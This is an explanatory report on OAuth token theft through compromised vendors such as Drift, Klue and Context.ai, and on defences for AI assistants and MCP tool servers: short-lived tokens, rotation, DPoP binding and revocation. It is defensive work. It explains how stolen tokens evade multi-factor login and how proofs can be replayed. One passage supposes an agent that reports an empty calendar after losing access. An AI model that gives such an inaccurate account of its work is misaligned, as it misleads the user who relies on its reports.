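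Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and alerted Klue on 12 June, the day after the attacker added the code. Klue shut down the affected parts of the service that morning and replaced its OAuth credentials. This response was much faster than in the Drift case, but it did not prevent all theft. Datadog Security Labs' *Detecting The Klue Supply Chain Attack In Salesforce Instances* (2026) reports that the attacker had already begun querying customers' accounts at Salesforce and at Gong, a service for sales teams, by the time Klue warned customers on 13 June.

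The security company Huntress, one of the victims, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attackers had copied business contacts, price quotes and sales messages, but no passwords. The attackers, who called themselves Icarus, then tried to extort money from affected organisations. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists nine of the services the stolen tokens gave access to, including Google Drive, Slack and Zoom.

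Encrypting the stored tokens might not have helped Klue, because the attacker changed the program that handled them. An IP address restriction like Okta's might have failed too. Klue says the suspicious activity originated from its integration service, and if that means Klue's own servers sent the requests, the restriction would have let them through.

### Who agreed to the access?

The Drift and Vercel cases differ most in how the vendor got access in the first place:

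| | Drift's customers | Vercel |
|---|---|---|
| Who consented | An administrator, in the normal setup | An employee |
| How broad the access was | Enough to read support cases, user records, accounts and sales opportunities | "Allow All" permissions in Google Workspace |
| Whether the organisation knew | Yes, at least the administrator who set up the connection | Vercel doesn't say, and Context.ai says Vercel was not a customer |
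| Where the attacker found further secrets | The text of support cases | Customers' environment variables |

Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the second case a double supply chain attack, because the intruder went through Context.ai to Vercel and then to Vercel's customers. That describes the route fairly, but Wiz also counts Vercel among Context.ai's customers, when it was one employee who had signed up for the tool. The difference matters to a security team because a list of the company's suppliers would have included Drift but probably not Context.ai.

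The right person had approved each Drift connection, but the connections still gave broad access. At Cloudflare, the chat agent let website visitors contact the company, but the stolen credential could export the text of support cases in bulk. Salesloft doesn't publish the exact permissions, so it isn't clear whether Drift needed this access or whether customers could have refused it. Cloudflare now recommends giving each integration only the access its job requires and never connecting a vendor through an administrator's account.

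### Could multi-factor login have helped?

Multi-factor login, which asks for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, wouldn't have stopped the attacker from using Drift's tokens. Konthalapally writes in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that the stolen tokens bypassed it completely. A user goes through the extra check when signing in, before the service issues the token, and later requests need only the token. The stolen tokens would have worked even if every employee of Drift's customers had used a hardware security key.

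A second factor might have helped at other points. Nobody has explained how the attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account, so the account may have lacked one. But that attacker also used personal access tokens, which work without a second factor, and so did the attacker at Klue. Both companies have since stopped using these tokens.

At Vercel, the intruder used an employee's Google account to get into the employee's Vercel account. A second factor that couldn't be obtained through the Google account, such as a passkey on the employee's own device, might have blocked that step. Vercel recommends passkeys and authenticator apps to its customers, but doesn't say what protected the employee's account.

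### Approving connections before they exist

Suppose Ana finds an AI tool that makes slides and signs up with her work account. If her employer lets staff authorize any application, she clicks "Allow" and the vendor receives a token for the company's data. The security team may never hear about it. If the employer allows only approved applications, an administrator first reviews the vendor and the permissions it requests. The administrator might let the tool create files but refuse it access to her mail.

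Vercel could have stopped the attack at this point by blocking or narrowing the employee's grant. But reviewing every application would be slow, and employees who don't want to wait may use a personal account that the company can't see. An employer could automatically allow tools that request only a name and email address, and review those that request permission to read mail or files.

Approval would have helped less in the Drift case, because the customers had chosen the product and its vendor was legitimate. Okta concludes that a compromised supplier can lead to a data breach at even the best-defended organisation. A company therefore also needs an inventory of the applications that already have access, so it can act when it learns that one application's tokens have been stolen.

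For each application, the inventory should record:

- its client ID, since names can be ambiguous
- who consented, and for which accounts
- what it may read or change
- which internet addresses the vendor's servers use
- when it last used its access

The client ID is useful in an emergency. Vercel published the client ID of Context.ai's Google application and urged administrators to check whether anyone in their organisation had used it. A company with an inventory could find those employees in minutes. The list of addresses makes a restriction like Okta's possible, and the date of last use helps administrators find forgotten connections. Context.ai, for example, shut down its consumer product in March, but closing a product doesn't cancel tokens a thief has already copied.

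Knowing what kind of data an application can reach also helps. Cloudflare searched its support cases for tokens after the attacker had taken the cases. If a company regularly searches its cases and removes any credentials it finds, a later attacker will have less to steal, whichever integration they use.

Sign-in providers are making such inventories easier to keep. *Microsoft introduces security upgrades to tackle ShinyHunters* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Microsoft responded to attacks by the ShinyHunters group by announcing better visibility and stronger controls for OAuth-connected applications. These tools can show an administrator that Ana has connected the slide maker to her work account, but not which other companies hold the slide maker's tokens. Context.ai's product relied on another company's service for its connections, so an administrator reviewing the product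 would also have had to ask Context.ai about that company.

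## How much do short-lived and bound tokens limit the damage?

Ana's employer can't prevent a break-in at a vendor, but a service can make the tokens it issues less useful to a thief. It can make them expire sooner, or bind each one to a cryptographic key so that a copied token doesn't work without the key. Both measures help a great deal against some thefts and very little against others.

### Half a lifetime on average

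If a token lasts for a time *L* and a thief copies it at a random moment, it has *L*/2 left on average:

| Lifetime | Average time left | Chance that at least three minutes are left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 40% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 95% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 99.8% |
| 90 days | 45 days | over 99.99% |

A short-lived token can still give an attacker enough time to steal data. The attacker who copied Cloudflare's support cases in 2025 completed the export in just over three minutes. But the attacker had first spent five days exploring the account, and a single one-hour token would have expired long before the export began.

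Short lifetimes help most when a thief gets old copies of tokens. Suppose a tool server has wrongly recorded access tokens in its log, and a thief gets 30 days of entries. If the tokens last an hour, only those from the final hour of the 720 can still work, whereas if they last 90 days, every token in the log may still work.

Shorter lifetimes also make assistants more dependent on the authorization server. A busy assistant renews a one-hour token up to 24 times a day and a five-minute token up to 288 times. If the authorization server is down for ten minutes, every assistant with five-minute tokens stops working.

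### When the thief can get new tokens

The arithmetic applies only if the thief has one access token and no way to get another. A thief who also has the refresh token can request a new access token every hour. If the refresh token lasts 90 days, the average time left is 45 days again. If each renewal comes with a new refresh token that lasts another 90 days, the thief may keep access indefinitely.

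An attacker who controls the tool server doesn't need the refresh token, because new access tokens keep arriving. If the attacker controls the server for a time *T* and each access token lasts for a time *L*, the attacker has access to an active user's data for about *T* + *L*/2. After eight days of control, one-hour tokens add an average of half an hour. Five-minute tokens would add only two and a half minutes, but they wouldn't shorten the eight days.

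### How rotation reveals a theft

With refresh token rotation, each refresh token works once. Suppose a thief has copied Ana's current refresh token, R1, from her assistant:

1. The assistant's access token expires. The assistant sends R1 to the authorization server and receives a new access token and a new refresh token, R2.
2. The authorization server marks R1 as used, but keeps a record that R1 and R2 come from the same consent.
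3. The thief sends R1. The authorization server refuses it and concludes that two parties have had the same token.
4. The server can't tell which of them is the thief, so it also revokes R2. Ana has to sign in again.

If the assistant has already used R1, the thief gets nothing from it. If the thief uses R1 first, the thief receives R2 and can keep renewing it until the assistant next sends R1. The authorization server then detects the reuse and revokes the thief's latest refresh token. It also revokes the grant behind that token, according to the current draft of OAuth 2.1, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026). The thief's last access token may still work until it expires if the tool server checks only its signature and date.

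How long detection takes depends on when Ana's assistant next renews its token. If it renews every hour, the thief has about an hour before the theft is detected. If she closes the assistant for a two-week holiday, the thief has two weeks. If she reinstalls the assistant and signs in again, it may never send R1 again, in which case rotation won't reveal the theft. OAuth also recommends that unused refresh tokens expire, but that doesn't help here because the thief is using them.

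Rotation can also cause false alarms. An assistant that makes several calls at once may send R1 twice, and the second request looks like theft. In 2020, a Red Hat developer reported on the IETF OAuth mailing list that simultaneous requests from a web application had interfered with its token renewal. The fix made the software slower and more complicated.

Some developers avoid the problem by continuing to accept the previous refresh token. Cloudflare's OAuth library did this, and neilmadden-teya objected in *Allowing the previous refresh token makes RT rotation useless* that reuse of the old token then no longer reveals a theft. Some providers compromise by accepting the old token only for a strictly limited time.

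### What MCP requires

The July 2026 rules from the Model Context Protocol cover lifetime, storage and rotation, but with different force:

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Store tokens securely | Clients and servers | Required |
| Issue short-lived access tokens | Authorization servers | Recommended, without a figure |
| Rotate refresh tokens | Authorization servers, for public clients | Required |
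| Keep access tokens out of the query part of web addresses | Clients | Required |

A public client, such as a desktop program that can't keep a secret, has no credential of its own. A confidential client has a credential and must present it with the refresh token, so a thief needs both. The last rule in the table matters because servers routinely log the URLs that clients request.

These rules leave large gaps because they don't cover local servers' API keys or the tokens that the calendar provider issues. The November 2026 Model Context Protocol roadmap acknowledges that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens".

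### Signing each request

Rotation can reveal that someone has copied a token. Key binding aims to make the copy useless from the start. The main method for this on the web is DPoP, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define in the standard also known as RFC 9449. For Ana's assistant, it would work like this:

1. The assistant creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key, which it can show to anyone.
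2. When it requests a token, it includes the public key and a signature made with the private key.
3. The authorization server checks the signature and writes a hash of the public key into the access token.
4. For every call, the assistant signs a new proof and sends it to the tool server with the token.

The relevant parts of the token and one proof look like this, with descriptions in place of the long values:

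```
Access token:
{ "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "https://tools.example.net",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "hash of the public key" } }

Proof:
{ "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://tools.example.net/mcp",
  "iat": "time of signing",
  "jti": "unique number",
  "ath": "hash of the access token" }
```

The proof also contains the public key, which the tool server uses to check the signature. The server then hashes the key and compares the result with the hash in the token. It also checks that the proof is for the right method, address and token, and that the assistant signed it recently.

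A thief who has only the token can't sign a proof with Ana's key. The thief could sign with a different key, but that key's hash wouldn't match the one in the token. Changing the hash in the token would invalidate the authorization server's signature.

A log might contain proofs as well as tokens. A copied proof works only at the same address and for a short time, preferably seconds or minutes, and a server that stores each proof's unique number can reject the copy. Fett and colleagues admit that storing these numbers isn't always practical when several machines share the work. This is a particular weakness for MCP because calls to one tool server usually share a method and address. The function's name and arguments are in the body of the request, which the proof doesn't cover. If the server doesn't store the numbers, a thief with a token and a still-valid proof could send a different call.

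Binding also helps when an authorization server ignores the audience a client requested. A malicious tool server might then receive a token that is valid at Ana's calendar, but it couldn't use the token there without her assistant's key.

### Binding through the connection

Mutual TLS, defined for OAuth in RFC 8705, uses the encrypted connection to bind the token to the client's key. Normally only the server proves its identity when a connection opens. With mutual TLS, the client does too, by presenting a certificate and signing part of the opening exchange with its private key. The IETF's *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* explains that the authorization server links a fingerprint of the client's public key to the token, and the receiving service checks that fingerprint against the key used for the current connection.

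Binding tokens to certificates suits connections between companies' servers better than assistants that run in a browser, where certificates are awkward for users. It also complicates hosting, because many platforms end the encrypted connection at a shared proxy in front of the tool server, and the proxy then has to pass on the certificate details. If the proxy also lets through details that a caller made up, the caller can fake the proof that a token belongs to it.

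### Where to keep the key

If the assistant saves its private key in a file beside the token, a thief can copy both. The key should be in a hardware or software security module that signs data but never releases the key. Browsers can also create keys that a web page can use but not export.

Malware on Ana's computer may still be able to use the key the way the assistant does. It can request a proof and send it to the attacker, who then makes the call from elsewhere. As with an API key held by a local proxy, the attacker loses this access when Ana shuts down her computer.

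The malware could also prepare proofs with future dates and send them out before the computer shuts down. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the server chose. Without that check, the prepared proofs can work until the access token expires.

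In a web-based assistant, a malicious script may also be able to start a new authorization that needs no action from Ana and bind the resulting tokens to the attacker's own key. Those tokens would still work after she closed her browser.

A tool server could bind all of its users' calendar access tokens to one key in a hardware module, so that someone who copied the database couldn't use them. But DPoP doesn't bind refresh tokens for confidential clients, because those clients already have to present their own credential. If that credential is a secret in the same database, the thief can use it with the refresh tokens to get new access tokens bound to a different key. The tool server can prevent this by also proving its identity with a key that never leaves the module.

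### Who supports binding in late 2026?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't yet support binding as a standard feature. Its July 2026 specification lists neither RFC 9449 nor RFC 8705 among its standards, and it requires clients to send access tokens as ordinary bearer tokens. WorkOS wrote in April 2026 that MCP recommends bound tokens, but the July authorization rules make no such recommendation themselves and only refer developers to OAuth 2.1's general security advice.

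In *Update the Authorization specification for MCP servers*, localden (2025) recommended DPoP in an April 2025 draft but asked whether to require it, given the extra work for clients. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers had a DPoP proposal under review but didn't count it among their priorities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). By August, they had made finishing DPoP and spreading its use a priority (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

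It was still unfinished in November, when the maintainers moved the next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027. Proposals for that release must be final by about mid-January, and in late November the Model Context Protocol index listed no DPoP proposal as accepted or final.

Some other systems already use binding. According to WorkOS, the protocol behind the social network Bluesky requires DPoP for every authorized request, and the open-banking standard FAPI 2.0 accepts it as one of two binding methods. Oracle supports mutual TLS in its Access Manager product, and Semicolony's *DPoP*, a brief glossary entry, lists Auth0 and Okta as supporting DPoP. But these examples don't show that Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Slack or Salesforce accept bound tokens for the data that tool servers use. An operator has to check each service itself, not just its sign-in system, because a service that doesn't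 recognise DPoP will probably accept a bound token as an ordinary one, without any proof.

As a partial measure that doesn't depend on the tool server, an authorization server can bind only the refresh token and issue ordinary access tokens. A stolen access token would still work until it expired, but a thief couldn't renew it without the key. Ana's assistant and its authorization server could do this now, although MCP would still require them to rotate the refresh token.

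### Which defence helps against which theft

The last column of this table assumes that the receiving service checks proofs and that the key is in a module that won't release it. The row for a stolen database assumes that the thief has copied the stored tokens but doesn't control the server.

| What the thief has | Short life | Refresh token rotation | Key binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaked log with access tokens | Strong, because most have expired | No effect | Strong, except for very recent proofs that the server would accept twice |
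| A copied configuration file with an API key | No effect, because the key usually doesn't expire | No effect | No effect, because the service accepts the key from anyone |
| A copied configuration file with OAuth tokens | Weak if it includes a refresh token | Reveals the theft once both the thief and the user's program have sent the same refresh token | Strong |
| A stolen token database | Weak, because it includes refresh tokens | Reveals the theft in the same way, if the upstream service rotates tokens for tool servers | Strong for access tokens; refresh tokens depend on the tool server's own credential |
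| Control of the tool server | Weak, because new tokens keep arriving | Weak, because the attacker can use the server's own copy | Weak during the break-in, but copied tokens stop working once the attacker loses access to the key |

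## What must be revoked and replaced after a compromise?

Even with short lifetimes and key binding, some stolen credentials still work after a compromise, so the operator has to cancel them. That can mean ending a session, revoking a grant, disabling an OAuth application or rotating a key. Choosing the wrong action may leave the attacker's access intact.

### What each action leaves working

A grant is the permission Ana gave an application when she consented, and the application's tokens for her account depend on it. Rotating a key means creating a new one and cancelling the old one.

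| Action | What it stops | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| End a session | One signed-in browser or application | OAuth tokens and API keys |
| Revoke a grant | One application's access to one user's account | Access tokens already issued, until they expire; other users' grants |
| Disable an OAuth application | New tokens for all of that application's users | Access tokens already issued, until they expire; API keys |
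| Rotate a key | Every copy of the old key | All other credentials, and any account the thief created with the key |

With some providers, the application's grant survives a change to Ana's password because the application doesn't use the password after she has consented. For the Context.ai theft, Wiz advised administrators both to revoke the application's grant and to replace the affected users' credentials.

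### Why a revoked token can still work

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines the standard way for a client to cancel a token. The tool server sends the token to the authorization server and identifies itself as the client. The authorization server checks that it issued the token to that client, then cancels it. Ana's employer can't use this method for tokens that a vendor holds, because the vendor is the client. Ana or an administrator has to revoke the grant in the provider's settings instead.

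The standard requires authorization servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If Ana's provider supports both, revoking her refresh token should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. Otherwise, a stolen access token keeps working until it expires.

An authorization server returns success for a revocation request even if the token was already invalid, which can mislead an operator. Suppose a thief has used Ana's refresh token and received a newer one in exchange. The tool server submits its old copy for revocation and gets a success message, but the thief's token may still work unless the provider cancels the whole grant.

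If the calendar checks only an access token's signature and claims, it never contacts the authorization server, so it keeps accepting a revoked token until the token expires. The developer guide *Revoking Access* explains that the operator then has to either refuse to issue new tokens and wait for the old ones to expire, or send each service a list of revoked tokens to check against.

With token introspection (RFC 7662), the calendar service checks with the authorization server whether a token is active. According to Richer (2015), in *OAuth Introspection*, "active" usually means that the server issued the token, that the token hasn't expired or been revoked, and that the service making the check may accept it. Checking on every call takes time, so some services cache the result. *Token Introspection Endpoint* warns that a revoked token can then keep working until the cached result expires.

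Suppose the authorization server issues Ana a one-hour token at 9:50 and revokes it at 10:00:

| How the calendar checks the token | When a stolen copy stops working |
|---|---|
| Signature and claims only | 10:50 |
| Introspection, with answers stored for five minutes | 10:05 at the latest |
| Introspection on every call | 10:00, plus any delay while the authorization server's machines update each other |

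### Two hundred grants and three keys

Suppose an attacker has taken over a tool server that reads calendars for 200 people. It stores an access token and a refresh token for each of them, and three shared API keys for room bookings, support tickets and maps. The operator could respond in this order:

1. Stop the leak. The operator disconnects the server from the network and saves its logs, but doesn't delete the token database yet, because each revocation request has to include the token.
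2. Disable the application at the calendar provider. This one change stops all 200 refresh tokens from producing new access tokens. If access tokens last an hour, the last stolen one expires within the hour.
3. Revoke the refresh tokens. Otherwise they might work again when somebody re-enables the application. The operator can send 200 requests or ask the provider to cancel every grant at once.
4. Replace the keys. The operator cancels the three API keys and puts new ones only on a freshly built server. The attacker may also have copied the tool server's client secret and the key it uses to sign its own tokens, so the operator replaces those too.
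5. Search the logs. The attacker may have altered the tool server's records, so the operator also asks the upstream services for theirs. Requests from unfamiliar addresses are suspicious, as are new accounts, keys or MCP clients that nobody recognises.
6. Replace secrets found in the data that the attacker read. If the attacker opened support tickets, the operator searches them for passwords and keys and warns the owners.
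7. Reconnect the users. Each of the 200 people consents again, preferably in small groups at first.

Steps 2 and 3 can conflict. A revocation request carries the application's own credentials, so a provider might refuse it once the application is disabled. The operator should find out beforehand whether the provider does this, and either send the requests before disabling the application or have the provider cancel the grants.

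A 2023 attack on Cloudflare shows why step 5 includes new accounts. Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas report in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* that an attacker used a stolen service account to create an ordinary-looking user in Cloudflare's Atlassian software, which held its internal wiki and bug reports. That user would have kept its access after Cloudflare disabled the service account. Cloudflare found the user 48 minutes after disabling the service account.

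### New keys for the intruder

Suppose the operator starts with step 4. At 10:00, they create a new ticket key and install it on the tool server, which the attacker still controls. The attacker reads the new key as soon as the server loads it. At 10:30, the operator removes the attacker from the server, but the attacker still has the new key, which the operator believes is safe.

Operators can revoke an old key immediately, because doing so can only reduce the attacker's access, but they have to wait before installing the new one. Nobody can use the ticket functions in between, so operators are tempted to do both at once.

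In late February 2026, an attacker stole a privileged token from the build system of Trivy, a security scanner. The maintainers disclosed the theft and replaced credentials on 1 March, but OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) reports that they didn't revoke all the old ones at the same time. The process took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

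On 19 March, the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy. The maintainers contained that attack in about three hours, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), but the attacker returned on 22 March. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, says that some old credentials had remained valid after the first rotation. This left the attacker with a way in 18 days later. It is plausible that the attacker also stole new credentials, but Aqua Security doesn't confirm it.

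### After the Drift theft

Several companies had to cancel the access that the attacker gained from Drift, the chat agent whose stored tokens opened its customers' accounts:

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce | Revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google | Announced that it had revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace |
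| Late August | Salesforce | Disabled Drift's connections to Salesforce, Slack and the marketing service Pardot |
| 5 September | Salesloft | Took Drift offline |
| 16 September | Salesloft | Brought Drift back, with some connections still disabled |

Salesforce could revoke the tokens centrally because it had issued them, so customers didn't need to find their own connections first. It also removed Drift from its application marketplace. The revocation still came 12 days after the first known theft from a customer. The Google Workspace email tokens were revoked 19 days after their misuse, which Larsen and colleagues date to 9 August.

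By the time Drift went offline, Salesloft had rotated the OAuth client keys that it managed, which it says invalidated all the affected tokens. But it couldn't cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services. Those customers had to look up their connections in Drift's settings and revoke the keys at each service.

Salesloft also asked customers to reconnect too early. Its first notice, on 20 August, asked administrators to reconnect Drift to Salesforce immediately, and a later one told customers with API keys to replace them and reconnect. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, so anyone who followed this advice gave new credentials to a system that investigators hadn't yet cleared. Salesloft reported no signs of continuing malicious activity at the time, and there is no public evidence that the attacker stole the new credentials.

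Cloudflare's cleanup extended beyond Drift. After hearing from Salesloft and Salesforce on 23 August, Cloudflare disabled the Drift user account, revoked its client ID and secrets, and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions. It also disconnected every other outside service from Salesforce, and between 26 and 29 August it started reconnecting them with new secrets and stricter controls.

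Cloudflare searched the stolen support cases for its own tokens, using known patterns and unusually random text. It told the affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft. Until then, they did not know that they might need to replace passwords they had put in support tickets.

A company can't always rely on others to notify it. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, investigated even though it had received no notice that the theft affected it. Its Salesforce account was unaffected, but it found one email account exposed through Drift Email.

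### After the Context.ai theft

Context.ai shut down its compromised cloud environment in March 2026, after the attacker had taken users' tokens, but its *Security Update* dates the discovery of the theft to 19 April. Users therefore had no warning about their tokens for at least 19 days after the shutdown. The company doesn't say when anyone revoked them.

Vercel told customers to replace the secrets in their ordinary environment variables before deleting a project or account, because a stolen secret may still give access to a production system. If a customer deletes a project that contains a database password, the database will keep accepting that password. Marking the variable as sensitive after the theft doesn't help, since the intruder may already have read it.

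Under the advice, customers also had to replace any tokens they had created to let automated programs past Vercel's restrictions on who may open an application.

Vercel kept searching its logs, including records of who had read environment variables. It found a few accounts with signs of compromise that seemed unrelated to the April incident, and contacted those customers too. The cleanup took almost six months from the first announcement.

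### What a published identifier can find

On 19 April, Vercel published the client ID of Context.ai's Google application about seven hours before it explained how the attack had begun. This let other companies start checking whether they were exposed without waiting for the explanation.

Wiz describes how a Google Workspace administrator could use the ID:

1. Search the list of connected applications for the ID.
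2. Search the logs for every user who had authorized it.
3. Check whether each user's token was still active, and revoke the grant if so.
4. Look up the scopes each user had granted, and search the logs of the matching services, such as mail or files, for unusual activity.

Step 2 matters even if no grant is still active. An employee who tried the product in 2025 and later removed it wouldn't appear in the current list, but an attacker might have used the token before the removal.

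The ID worked only for Google. Context.ai also offered sign-in through Microsoft's Entra ID, with a separate application for each customer, so Entra administrators had to search by name or by Context.ai's own identifiers. Nobody has published a count of the companies that found a connection this way.

### What slows the work down

In the example with 200 users, the operator at least knew about all three keys. In 2023, Cloudflare had to replace thousands of credentials after a break-in at its sign-in provider, Okta, and missed four. Prince and colleagues say staff mistakenly believed these four were unused. The attacker began trying them 27 days after the Okta compromise and used some to enter the Atlassian software.

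A key that several systems share is also hard to replace. If the ticket tool shares its key with a nightly report and a website form, revoking the key stops all three. In a routine rotation, the operator can keep the old key valid while moving each system to the new one. After a theft, this would leave the thief's copy working, so the operator has to choose between an outage and continued exposure.

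Agents make outages more disruptive because they work unattended. When the operator revokes Ana's grant, her six o'clock summary fails while she is asleep. A badly written agent might treat the missing calendar as an empty one and tell her she has no appointments. An agent should instead report that it has lost access and ask her to reconnect.

Reconnecting also gives attackers an opening, because two hundred people who expect a message asking them to sign in again are easy to deceive with a fake one. The operator should announce the real procedure somewhere users already trust, such as the company's internal site.

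Precautionary disconnections can extend the outage to systems the attacker never used. Salesforce disconnected Salesloft's main sales platform along with Drift, although Salesloft reported no malicious activity there. Customers couldn't import records from Salesforce or use the platform's forecasts. According to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*, the connection was restored on the Sunday after Drift went offline, and Salesloft then had to help customers reconcile the data that had diverged.

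### Preparing before a theft

An operator can do much of the searching in advance. A useful inventory lists each credential, an owner who can answer questions about it, the systems that use it, the steps for revoking it and what will stop working once it is revoked. An owner might have told Cloudflare that the four "unused" credentials were in use. If nobody could identify an owner, the safe choice would have been to revoke them and see whether anything broke.

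The operator should store the inventory and the response plan outside the systems they cover. The attacker who got into Cloudflare's wiki and bug reports read tickets about replacing secrets and about the company's response to the Okta break-in.

Regular rotation is practice for replacing keys after a compromise, because it shows which programs break when a key changes. After the Drift theft, Cloudflare began replacing the secrets of its connected services every week. A stolen secret would then work for three and a half days on average, unless the thief could also get its replacement. Cloudflare hasn't reported how the change affected its response to later incidents.

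The evidence that preparation shortens exposure comes from single cases without a comparison. In 2023, an automatic alert reached Cloudflare's security team two minutes after an attacker gave a service account administrator rights, and the team disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert. By then, the attacker had already been in Cloudflare's Atlassian software for eight days. The alert sped up the response, but it couldn't make up for the four credentials that Cloudflare had failed to replace.

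Services can also send each other security warnings automatically. In 2013, Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that there was no standard way for an authorization server to notify other services immediately when it revoked an access token. The OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards, has since published the Shared Signals Framework, a common format for these warnings. For example, an identity provider could report that Ana's account is disabled, and her calendar service could then reject her tokens before they expire. Both services have to support the framework, and the calendar provider still decides how to respond.

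Such a signal saves time only after someone has noticed the problem. In the Drift case, it might have shortened the three days between the revocation on 20 August and the notice to Cloudflare, but not the 12 days before the revocation, when the companies hadn't yet acted on the theft. None of the companies involved in the Drift or Context.ai cleanups described using these signals, so the two cases don't show how much time the signals save.
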